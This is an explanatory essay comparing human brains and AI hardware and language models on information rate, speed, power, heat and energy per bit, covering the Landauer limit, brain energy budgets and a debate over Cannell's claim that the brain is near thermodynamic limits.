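Slow fingers don't seem to explain the figure of 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Another record holder memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. The order of a shuffled deck of cards contains 226 bits, and the fastest person in Zheng and Meister's survey memorised it at about 18 bits per second. Some of their other figures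 are higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that the mental control that selects what reaches awareness handles only 3 to 4 bits per second. They measured how accuracy changed as they varied the uncertainty of the stimuli and how long people saw them.

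The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. A cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister call the roughly hundred-millionfold gap between sensing and behaviour unexplained. Slow neurons can't fully explain it, since a single neuron firing a few times per second already transmits about 10 bits per second. Part of the gap comes from people doing one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

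The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

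Jiang (2026) makes a similar distinction in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a turn only a few times per second, but each turn also involves grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch, which the estimate doesn't count. Jiang adds that the measurements come from people physically performing fixed tasks, so they don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings.

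The estimate is therefore good evidence of how fast people can make and express choices, but not of how much processing each choice takes. For example, a doctor who studies a scan for ten minutes and then says whether a lump is cancerous has produced one bit.

### Language models on the same scale

The typist's calculation also works for language models. Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of two tokens per word, and Zheng and Meister's method gives about 5 bits per word. Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras therefore produces about 490 words, or 2,500 bits, per second. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 91 tokens per second, which is about 45 words per second at the same ratio.

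| Writer or speaker | Words per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typist | 2 | 10 |
| Person in conversation | 3.3 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 21 | 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 230 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 490 | 2,500 |

These models write about 10 to 250 times faster than the typist, far less than the millionfold difference in speed between computer and brain components. The fastest models are not the most capable. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon have the highest output speeds, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 have the highest intelligence scores.

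Long tasks take minutes even at these speeds. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis published times for AA-Briefcase, a test in which models use software tools to complete long tasks. GLM-5.2 took 16.3 minutes per task. GPT-5.5 took about half as long as Claude Opus 4.8 but scored lower than GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis estimated 28.5 minutes for Claude Fable 5, which wrote about 139,000 tokens per task.

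A typist would need almost ten hours to type that much. But a person doing the same task would write far less, because people don't write down most of their reasoning. Comparing writing speeds therefore exaggerates the model's lead. Measuring the real difference would require timing people on the same tasks and holding them to the same standard.

### The power needed to think faster

Power is the energy used per step multiplied by the number of steps per second. Cannell imagines a machine built like a brain, in which each artificial synapse both stores and processes information, and which draws 10 watts at 1 kHz. It uses 0.01 joules per step. If that stays the same at any speed, the machine draws:

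0.01 J × 1,000 steps per second = 10 watts at 1 kHz

0.01 J × 1 million steps per second = 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz (MHz)

0.01 J × 1 billion steps per second = 10 megawatts at 1 GHz

The faster machine needs more power but uses the same energy for the same piece of thinking. It could do 1,000 seconds' worth of thinking in one second, and would use 10,000 joules at either speed.

The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. If the machine is roughly the size of a brain, as Cannell assumes, each square centimetre of its surface would give off about as much heat as a GPU at 10 kilowatts. At 10 megawatts, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. A data centre can handle 10 megawatts by spreading its machines out, but then signals have further to travel. At half the speed of light, a signal covers 150 metres in one step at 1 MHz, so a 1 MHz machine could fill a building and still send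 a signal across it in a single step. At 1 GHz, the signal covers only 15 centimetres per step, so the machine would have to fit 10 megawatts into a space not much bigger than a head, or take many steps to send signals across a larger one.

Energy per step would probably also rise with speed. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy to switch a given transistor rises with the square of the voltage. Cannell estimates that circuits running at the brain's 0.07 volts could reach MHz speeds, but chips that run at GHz speeds use about 1 volt. The higher voltage would multiply the switching energy by about 200, so the 1 GHz machine would need 2 gigawatts rather than 10 megawatts.

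Upkeep has the opposite effect. Chips leak current, so like brains they use energy even when idle. If half of the 10 watts went to upkeep that didn't increase with speed, the 1 MHz machine would need about 5 kilowatts instead of 10. The 10-watt figure is uncertain too, since it depends on Cannell's claim that the brain is already close to its energy limit. A machine that used a hundredth as much energy per step could run at 1 MHz on 100 watts.

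Another problem is that 1 kHz, used as the brain's speed, is a peak rate. The average is about 0.7 spikes per second, and Cannell assumes that a synapse acts about 0.5 times per second. His example still works if speeding up the machine shortens every interval by the same factor. At 1 MHz, the average artificial neuron would then fire 700 times per second, which is a thousand times the brain's rate and takes a thousand times the power.

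The example doesn't work for a machine that updates every synapse at every tick. Even at 1 kHz, such a machine would perform about 1,400 times as many synaptic operations as the brain. If each one used as much energy as it does in Cannell's 10-watt brain, the totals would be:

| Clock speed | Synapses use energy only when a spike arrives | Every synapse updates at every tick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 10 watts | 14 kilowatts |
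| 1 MHz | 10 kilowatts | 14 megawatts |
| 1 GHz | 10 megawatts | 14 gigawatts |

### Speed and memory

A limit on how much data a machine can move per second also forces a tradeoff between speed and memory size. If the machine can move 100 terabytes per second, it can use all of a 100-terabyte memory once per second, or all of a 100-gigabyte memory a thousand times per second. Cannell thinks a large, slow memory is the more powerful choice, partly because a system that learns has to store what it has experienced. On this view, running slowly is a sensible way for the brain to use its small energy budget.

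Cerebras prioritizes speed by making chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, with fast memory right beside the arithmetic circuits. This memory takes six transistors per bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that even a machine as large as Cerebras's may need more memory outside the chip.

Users can also pay for speed. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that long requests to Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $225 per million output tokens in its fast mode, six times the normal $37.50. Prices don't measure energy use, but smaller batches would raise both the energy used per token and the expense.

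### How far the advantage extends

Machines are clearly faster at switching, sending signals, doing arithmetic and writing text. They can also act faster. Zheng and Meister point out that programs playing people at StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, have to slow down to a rate of actions that people can sustain.

It is less certain that anyone could run a brain-like network a thousand times faster than a brain. Doing so wouldn't violate the laws of physics, and Cannell's 10 kilowatts would be affordable. But if the network needed as much memory as the brain's estimated 59 to 590 terabytes, its builders would have to make all of it available at a thousand times the brain's speed. If the network also updated every synapse at every tick, they would need to supply 14 megawatts of power and remove the resulting heat.

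A machine's speed advantage on long tasks depends on how much of the work is thinking. In the estimate for Claude Fable 5, about 3.1 of the 28.5 minutes went on running software tools. Even if the model took no time, the task would finish only about nine times faster unless the tools sped up too. A faster model would speed up a chemist's work even less if a reaction had to run overnight.

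## How close is the brain to the physical minimum of energy?

In the example of a brain-like machine running on 10 watts, Cannell assumed that the brain already uses close to the least energy physics allows, which would leave engineers little room to cut the power. Other estimates put the brain's energy use between 1.26 and nearly 100 billion times the minimum. They all use the same formula for the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, the Landauer limit, but differ in how many bits the brain erases and how much of its energy to count.

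### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693.

A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the formula comes from. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule stands for 0 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means making sure that the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started:

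1. Pull out the partition, so that the molecule can wander through the whole volume V.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until only the left half, V/2, remains.
3. The molecule keeps striking the piston, with an average pressure of kT/v when the volume is v. Adding up the work from V down to V/2 gives kT ln 2.
4. The molecule's energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of that work must have left the box as heat.

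A better device can't go below this minimum, because the laws of motion never turn two different starting states into the same final state. When a bit is erased, the difference between its having been 0 and its having been 1 must remain in the motions of the surrounding molecules. The entropy of the surroundings therefore rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this with a microscopic glass bead that a laser held in one of two positions. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the heat came to the limit.

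At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the cost of one bit and the most erasures that the brain's 20 watts allow are:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 watts / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Sandberg gives the limit as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half the correct value, so his maximum is more than twice what it should be.

*Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) explains how electrical engineers reach the same limit in a different way. A channel with bandwidth B and signal power P can carry at most B log₂(1 + P/(BkT)) bits per second through thermal noise. As the signal gets weaker, this maximum approaches P/(kT ln 2), so each bit needs at least kT ln 2 of signal energy.

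Cooling a computer lowers T, and Sandberg suggests that very cold computers could do much better than the brain. In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvins, the limit is about a quarter of its value at room temperature. But a refrigerator must move the computer's heat into the warm room, and even an ideal one uses about three joules for every joule it removes, which cancels the saving.

Landauer's limit applies only to erased bits, so the minimum energy a calculation uses depends on how much information it discards. For example, a computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum starts with 16 bits and ends with about 8, so it must release at least the heat of about 8 erasures. Reversible computing, which avoids erasure, has no such minimum.

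### Where the brain's energy goes

Neurons get most of their energy from ATP, which cells make from glucose and oxygen. One ATP molecule provides about 20 kT of energy, according to *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*. At body temperature, that is 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A cell that used just one ATP molecule to erase each bit would therefore use about 29 times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

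Much of the ATP powers pumps in the neuron's membrane, which push sodium ions out and pull potassium ions in. Ions leak back even when the neuron is silent, so it constantly uses energy to maintain its resting potential, the voltage across the membrane between spikes. Spikes and the synaptic currents they trigger bring in more sodium, which the pumps also have to remove.

In 2001 the neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how the grey matter of rodents uses energy, assuming that each neuron fires four times per second. According to *Synapses*, they attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to currents in the receiving neurons, 13% to resting potentials, and 6% to recycling signalling chemicals and moving calcium. They based the energy used per spike partly on the squid's giant axon, where sodium and potassium channels are open together for longer than in mammals. More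 of the sodium and potassium flows therefore cancel each other, which wastes energy. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* cites a later estimate by Harris and colleagues of 22% for spikes and about 50% for currents in the receiving neurons.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the 2001 analysis to human cortex, but started from the cortex's measured glucose use. Blocking the ion pumps with a drug cuts the brain's energy use by about half, so he assigned half of the cortex's energy to the pumps. After he subtracted the energy needed to maintain resting potentials, only 13% of the total remained for spikes and the currents they cause. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, or about 0.2 billionths of a joule, with more than half going to currents in the receiving neurons. From these figures he calculated the low average of 0.16 spikes per second.

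| | 2001 budget, rodents | Revised budget, rodents | Lennie, human cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second | 4 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Spikes and the currents they cause | 81% | 72% | 13% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Everything else | 6% | 8% | 49% |

The budgets differ mainly because neurons in Lennie's budget fire 25 times less often and because he includes upkeep. Most of the last entry in his column is for work unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials along axons and dendrites and keeping the cells alive.

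Estimates of how the brain divides its energy are still being revised. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, measurements show that spikes use much less energy than the classic energy budget predicted, while recycling the packets of chemicals at synapses may use more than it predicted. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* puts the synapses' share of the brain's energy at about 80%.

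None of these budgets establishes which of the brain's energy uses should count as information processing. Upkeep erases no bits that matter to a thought, so excluding it brings the brain closer to the physical minimum. Excluding it makes sense when measuring how efficiently neurons compute, but a comparison with a machine should still use the full 20 watts.

### What a neuron uses per bit

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy the cortex uses to compute from the energy it uses to send the results elsewhere. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Both figures measure energy from ATP, whereas the usual 20 watts for the brain measures energy from glucose, nearly half of which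 cells lose as heat while making ATP.

Even when counting only 0.1 watts, Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the ideal energy per bit. A rough check gives a similar answer. If the cortex's 16 billion neurons each produced 10 bits per second, 0.1 watts would come to 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit, or about 200 million times the Landauer limit.

In 1998, Laughlin and two colleagues had found comparable energy use, based on measurements from blowfly eyes. Sending a bit took about 10⁴ ATP molecules across a chemical synapse, and 10⁶ to 10⁷ as a spike or a smoothly varying voltage. Each ATP molecule supplies 29 times the minimum energy per bit, so the synapse used about 290,000 times the minimum and the other signals used 29 million to 290 million times the minimum.

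The answer can change enormously for a single cell, depending on which part of its activity counts as computation. Levy and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a neuron's membrane stores charge like a capacitor. Inputs raise its voltage by 16 millivolts, from −66 to −50, at which point the neuron fires and starts again. With a capacitance of 300 picofarads, the energy for each spike is:

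½ × (3 × 10⁻¹⁰) × (0.066² − 0.050²) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules

They assume that the timing of a spike conveys 6 bits, so each bit takes about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 16 million times the limit. The model leaves out the leakage of charge and the inhibitory inputs that push the voltage back down. Including both raises the energy per bit about a hundredfold, to more than a billion times the limit.

Next they consider the size of a single input when it reaches the start of the axon, where spikes begin. If about 5,000 inputs together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes about 3.2 microvolts. Heat alone makes the voltage of such a membrane fluctuate by about 3.8 microvolts. The average input is therefore about as small as it can be without being lost in the noise, so by this measure the neuron is near the limit.

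Levy and colleagues reconcile the two results by treating the journey from the synapse to the start of the axon as communication, which accounts for 99.998% of the energy. They hypothesize, but have not measured, that the remaining step, in which the last few inputs open the sodium channels that start the spike, uses close to kT ln 2 per bit. Even if they are right, the neuron still needs the other 99.998%, because inputs have to reach the channels before they can be added up.

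### Evidence that neurons save energy

*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering a neuron during a spike is only 25% more than the theoretical minimum for producing a spike in a cell membrane. So a spike can be nearly as efficient as a cell membrane allows and still use millions of times more energy than the Landauer limit for the information it carries.

Some synapses also seem to have evolved to transmit the most information per unit of energy, rather than the most information overall. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier work on the synapses connecting the retina to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A spike arriving at one of these synapses triggers a current in the receiving neuron. A larger current would transmit more information, but both larger and smaller currents would transmit less information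 per unit of energy.

Modest signals have an advantage because information grows slowly with the number of inputs. In the model of Levy and colleagues, the information from n active synapses grows as ½ log₂ n, while the energy grows in proportion to n. Quadrupling the number of active synapses therefore quadruples the energy used but adds only one bit. Laughlin's results suggested the same strategy of dividing information among many weak pathways instead of sending it all through a strong one. This strategy may explain why many synapses in the cortex often fail to release any signalling chemical when a spike arrives.

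Levy and Calvert tested the idea on a whole neuron. They calculated that it would get the most bits per joule if it took about 2,000 successful synaptic transmissions to make it fire, close to the 2,500 they obtained by another method. The match is good for such a simple theory, though it depends on their definition of computation.

Neurons also use a fixed amount of energy, however much information they carry. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* compared light-sensitive cells in four species of fly. In darkness, a cell used about 20% of its maximum energy to maintain its resting potential. Energy use rose with brighter light, but the energy per bit fell because the fixed amount was spread over more information. So the same cell can be closer to the physical minimum in bright light than in dim light.

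All of this is evidence that evolution made good use of the parts it had, but it doesn't show that better parts are impossible. Some molecular machinery comes much closer to the physical minimum, which makes the neuron's distance from it look like a consequence of scale. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, describes ribosomes, which build proteins, as very energy-efficient. But he expects an axon to be very far from the limit, because it uses complicated machinery to carry a single bit. A spike moves huge numbers of ions, all carrying the same message.

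### From eleven orders of magnitude to almost none

The brain's distance from the limit is the power it uses divided by the minimum power needed to erase the same number of bits, which is the number of bits it erases per second times 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

| Estimate | Power counted | Bits erased per second | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's entropy estimate | 20 W | 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
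| One bit per synaptic operation | 20 W | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁷ to 10⁸ |
| Levy and Calvert | 0.1 W | about 3 × 10¹¹ (implied) | 10⁸ |
| Ma and Guo | 3 W | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.26 |

Sandberg obtained the largest distance from the minimum by estimating how quickly a network of neurons loses information about its past. Suppose someone knows the network's state to within a small range. As the neurons interact, small differences grow, and the range of possible states widens. Each time that range doubles, one bit of information is lost. In 2010, Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf found that a network of very simple model neurons loses roughly one bit per neuron for each spike. With 100 billion neurons each firing about once per second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second. At the Landauer limit, that would require only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, while the brain uses 20.

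This counts each spike as a single yes-or-no decision and leaves out everything that went into making that decision. Sandberg calls the result a very weak bound. Counting one bit for each synaptic operation instead gives at least several hundred times as many bits, because each spike reaches thousands of synapses. However, these bits are copies of the same spike, and erasing a copy need not release any heat if the original is still available to compare it with. Which count to use therefore depends on how a machine erases the copies, and the higher one suits a machine that discards each copy separately, as a brain does.

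Levy and Calvert's result implies nearly as few bits as Sandberg's. The two distances from the physical minimum differ mostly because Levy and Calvert count 0.1 watts of power, while Sandberg counts 20.

At the other extreme, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) concludes that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit, an efficiency of 79%. They simulated small groups of neurons with their cell bodies arranged on a sphere, the layout that used the least energy in their calculations. The groups usually settled into repeating patterns of spikes, even when started in different ways. Ma and Guo treat these patterns as stored information and a change from one pattern to another as erasure.

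From this model they estimated that the human brain could perform at most 6.24 × 10¹⁸ double-precision operations per second. (Double precision stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits.) Their minimum power of 2.37 watts is what results if every operation erases 128 bits, the length of its two inputs:

6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 2.37 watts

They then compare it with about 3 watts that they say experiments show the brain using for computing and communication.

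Almost every number in this calculation is open to doubt. Ma and Guo say that their model is not well suited to floating-point operations. Neurons don't multiply 16-digit numbers, and the synapses described earlier store about 4.7 bits each. Even a computer that did perform these operations would keep a 64-bit result, so it would erase 64 bits on balance, not 128. That change alone halves the minimum power and doubles the distance from the limit. Ma and Guo's second method of converting the model's activity into operations gives 1.72 × 10¹⁸ per second, which would put the brain at 4.6 times the limit.

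The comparison also pairs the brain's measured power with a theoretical maximum for the number of bits it erases. If the brain normally erases far fewer bits, it is far less efficient than the ratio suggests. If each synaptic operation erased one bit, for example, the same 3 watts would be 1.4 million to 14 million times the limit.

The 3 watts is uncertain too. Ma and Guo credit it to Lennie, who gives no figure in watts. His ATP figures convert to about 2.4 watts for all the ion pumping in the cortex, of which only about 0.6 watts is due to spikes and synaptic currents. His figures exclude the rest of the brain, whereas the 2.37 watts is for all 86 billion neurons.

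Ma and Guo describe their minimum as a rough reference, yet they infer from it that evolution has brought the brain almost to its limit. They also treat the high efficiency as evidence for their model, but the efficiency is high because of the number of operations, which they took from the model.

Other claims that the brain is near the limit also depend on counting very small or very detailed operations. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) treats individual events inside ion channels as logical operations, each using exactly the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. It estimates that the cortex performs 1.2 × 10²¹ of these operations per second, which would take about 3.6 watts. That is within the brain's power supply, but the paper assumes this efficiency. Establishing it would require evidence that each event does a separate piece of useful computing.

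Sandberg calls synapses fairly efficient based on a similar comparison. He divides the erasures that 20 watts allows among all the brain's synapses and compares each share with the arithmetic needed to simulate a synapse using the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. With the corrected Landauer limit, each share is only about seven times the number of arithmetic operations. But as with the air molecules in a bicycle pump, simulating every detail may take far more arithmetic than the synapse's function requires.

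### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size, disputing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that it is about six orders of magnitude away. Cannell's minimum is much higher than kT ln 2 for each synaptic operation because he adds energy that he considers unavoidable for reliability, precision and wiring. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil challenged all three additions in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

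**Reliability.** A stored bit needs an energy barrier between 0 and 1, or heat will flip it at random. The chance that heat flips the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so a slightly higher barrier makes errors much rarer. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) allows an error about once in a hundred tries, while a barrier of 1 eV makes errors extremely rare. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.02 eV, so Cannell concludes that reliable computing takes up to 50 times as much energy.

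DaemonicSigil answers that a machine needs this energy to hold the bit but doesn't have to lose the energy as heat. In principle, it could lower the barrier gradually and recover the energy, let the bit change, and then reuse the energy to raise the barrier again. Only kT ln 2 has to leave as heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell replies that brains and ordinary chips don't recover this energy, and that the passage DaemonicSigil relies on, from a paper by the computer scientist Michael Frank, is about hypothetical reversible machines. Physics does allow the energy to be recovered, as DaemonicSigil says, but Cannell is right that brains and ordinary chips don't recover it.

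**Precision.** Cannell thinks a synapse does the equivalent of multiplying numbers with up to 8 bits of precision. Its signal is analogue: the total charge of many ions. If N ions arrive partly at random, their number varies by about √N. Distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number therefore requires at least 256² ions, or about 65,000. Cannell assumes 100,000, which at a little under 0.1 eV each comes to about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. The brain would then need 0.1 to 1 watt to perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

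DaemonicSigil objects that no law of physics requires an analogue signal. Digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 eV, or roughly 1/20,000 of Cannell's figure. Cannell answers that a real digital multiplier contains many switches and wires, and that conventional ones release heat at every step. He estimates that digital and analogue multipliers need about the same energy at 8 bits, and that analogue ones need less at lower precision.

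How close a synapse is to the physical minimum depends on which operation it is assumed to perform. Sandberg cites about 10⁵ ATP molecules, or 10⁻¹⁴ joules, for one synaptic transmission. That is roughly 10 times Cannell's minimum for analogue multiplication, about 200,000 times the minimum energy for erasing 16 bits, and over 3 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. The last ratio is close to Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude, so he and Cannell may both be describing the same synapse correctly but assuming that it does different amounts of computation.

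Cannell's figure also depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. He cites measurements that put the average precision of some synapses at about 5 bits. Five bits is 32 levels, which would require only about 1,000 ions. A synapse using 10⁻¹⁴ joules would then be using more than 600 times the minimum energy. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but argues that the most precise ones account for most of the total energy. He adds that artificial networks need about 8 bits per weight to learn well, though they can run on fewer.

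In an online discussion, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a commenter asked how the brain could be near the limit when each spike releases about 10,000 molecules of signalling chemical at a synapse, all of which the cell must then take back up. Cannell said that a synapse has to store a weight, multiply by it and update it, and that it needs that many molecules to do this precisely. The commenter replied that this didn't explain the 10,000-fold redundancy. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how much a synapse's behaviour changes when it releases slightly more or less of the chemical. If small changes make no difference to what the brain can do, many of the molecules are redundant.

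**Wires.** Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiny devices, each of which uses energy to pass a bit to the next. He calculates that reliable signals need about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for each nanometre. At 10 bits per second, the brain's roughly one million kilometres of axons and dendrites would then use about 1 watt, or perhaps 0.1 watts if signals were slower or less reliable. Levy and Calvert estimate that communication in the cortex uses 3.5 watts, which is 3.5 to 35 times as much and roughly consistent with Cannell's claim.

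DaemonicSigil points out that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could in principle recover the launch energy by slowing it down. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with little or no loss. Cannell had already considered both, but he thinks light's wavelength makes optical parts too large for the short connections that fill a chip, and that superconductors will remain impractical for the foreseeable future. These are engineering judgements, which a new kind of wire could overturn without violating any law of physics.

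In Cannell's analysis, longer wires use more energy, so the same network would need less if it were packed into a smaller space. He therefore puts the brain within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a machine of any size, a larger gap than his headline figure of one order of magnitude.

Cannell replied that he meant the limits of conventional, irreversible computers, which include brains and today's chips. He agreed that he should have stated this more consistently. He also agreed that reversible or quantum computers could eventually be more efficient, though he doubts that reversible ones will be practical. The organiser of the prize discussion sided with him, saying that the original essay had been clear about its scope.

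However, "irreversible" covers two kinds of loss. A machine can erase information, which takes at least the energy set by the Landauer limit, or it can discard the energy that held the information, which no physical law requires. Cannell's minimum includes both losses. A machine that erased bits but recovered most of its signal energy would still be irreversible in Landauer's sense, and could use far less energy than Cannell's minimum.

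## Do today's machines use less energy than a brain for the same work?

In a short essay, *What, Me Worry?* (2015), Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. That was at least half the power humanity used at the time. Krauss doubted that engineers could double efficiency 40 times, enough to match the brain, without changing how computers compute. He saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

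He didn't explain where the 10 terawatts came from, so Sandberg worked backwards. The world's computers then used an average of about 25 billionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, Krauss's computer would perform:

10¹³ watts / (25 × 10⁻⁹ joules) = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

That figure of 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second is 400,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. The average also included many old machines. The Titan X, a GPU of the time, used only 0.04 billionths of a joule per FLOP, so a computer built from Titan X chips could have performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 40 kilowatts. Sandberg added that GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well. If a mind needed 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, a Titan X would have had only about one sixty-millionth of the mind's capacity.

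Sharma (2026) estimates in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that AI hardware in real use now performs about 10¹² FLOP per joule, 40 times the Titan X's peak. Over those 11 years, efficiency doubled about every two years, though part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, a machine needs 1 kilowatt to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is still 50 times as much power as the brain uses, but far less than the trillion-fold gap Krauss gave.

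The factor of 50 depends on Carlsmith's figure and would change greatly with other figures. Sandberg warned that assuming a number of operations for the brain and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, counting only spikes arriving at synapses. That is more than most of the accelerators in his survey. He doesn't adjust for chip makers usually counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. By their count, a chip has to perform 7 to 70 trillion operations per joule to match the brain.

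Newer chips seem to reach this range. Sharma calculates from the manufacturer's peak speeds that Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, performs 4 trillion FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, 20 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 40 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Its 2026 successor, the R200, performs about 25 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The R200 is faster, but it draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, compared with 1 kilowatt for the B200, and much of its advantage comes from memory that delivers data almost three times as fast.

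These figures overstate the chips' performance because they are based on networks in which many weights are zero, and they include the multiplications that the chip skips as a result. The B200's 8-bit and 4-bit figures may also be about double what they should be, because Sharma's figures rise fivefold from 16 to 8 bits, while halving the number of bits normally only doubles a chip's speed.

In real use, chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Sharma's 1 trillion FLOP per joule allows for this, as well as for cooling and networking, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips used to run 46 AI models. Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, used 0.151 joules per token on a B200 in batches of 512 requests. At two operations per weight, each token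 takes 64 billion operations, so the chip performed about 0.4 trillion FLOP per joule. Sharma's figure is therefore reasonable, if slightly high.

Sharma concludes that the brain is still 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than machines, though his own numbers work out to 1.7 to 3.7. He assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which on 20 watts is 50 to 5,000 trillion FLOP per joule, compared with 1 trillion for machines. His higher estimates for the brain include what happens in the dendrites before a neuron fires, and then slower chemical signals.

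The size of the lead depends both on what counts as an operation in the brain and on whether the chip's figure is a peak:

| Count of the brain's operations | Against the R200's 4-bit peak | Against sustained use |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses only | From chip 3.6 times ahead to brain 2.8 times ahead | Brain 7 to 70 times ahead |
| Sharma's wider count | Brain 2 to 200 times ahead | Brain 50 to 5,000 times ahead |

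The comparison with sustained use is fairer because the brain's figure comes from its average firing rate, not its maximum. On that comparison, the brain is more efficient by either count, though the wider count may include far more arithmetic than the brain's tasks require.

Sharma also writes that a human cortex outperforms AI hardware that draws several hundred to several thousand watts at the same kind of pattern recognition. He bases this on the ratio of operations and doesn't report a test in which people and machines recognised the same patterns. Showing which uses less energy for the same work requires measuring the energy each uses to complete whole tasks.

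### Energy per word

Language is a convenient task to compare because people and machines both produce words. Olin-Ammentorp starts from a typical conversational speed of 200 words per minute, or 3.3 per second:

20 joules per second / 3.3 words per second = 6 joules per word

Someone who speaks at 100 words per minute uses 12 joules per word, and someone who speaks at 300 uses 4. The estimate for machines is based on measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips and an assumption of two tokens per word. The models used much less energy per word than people did.

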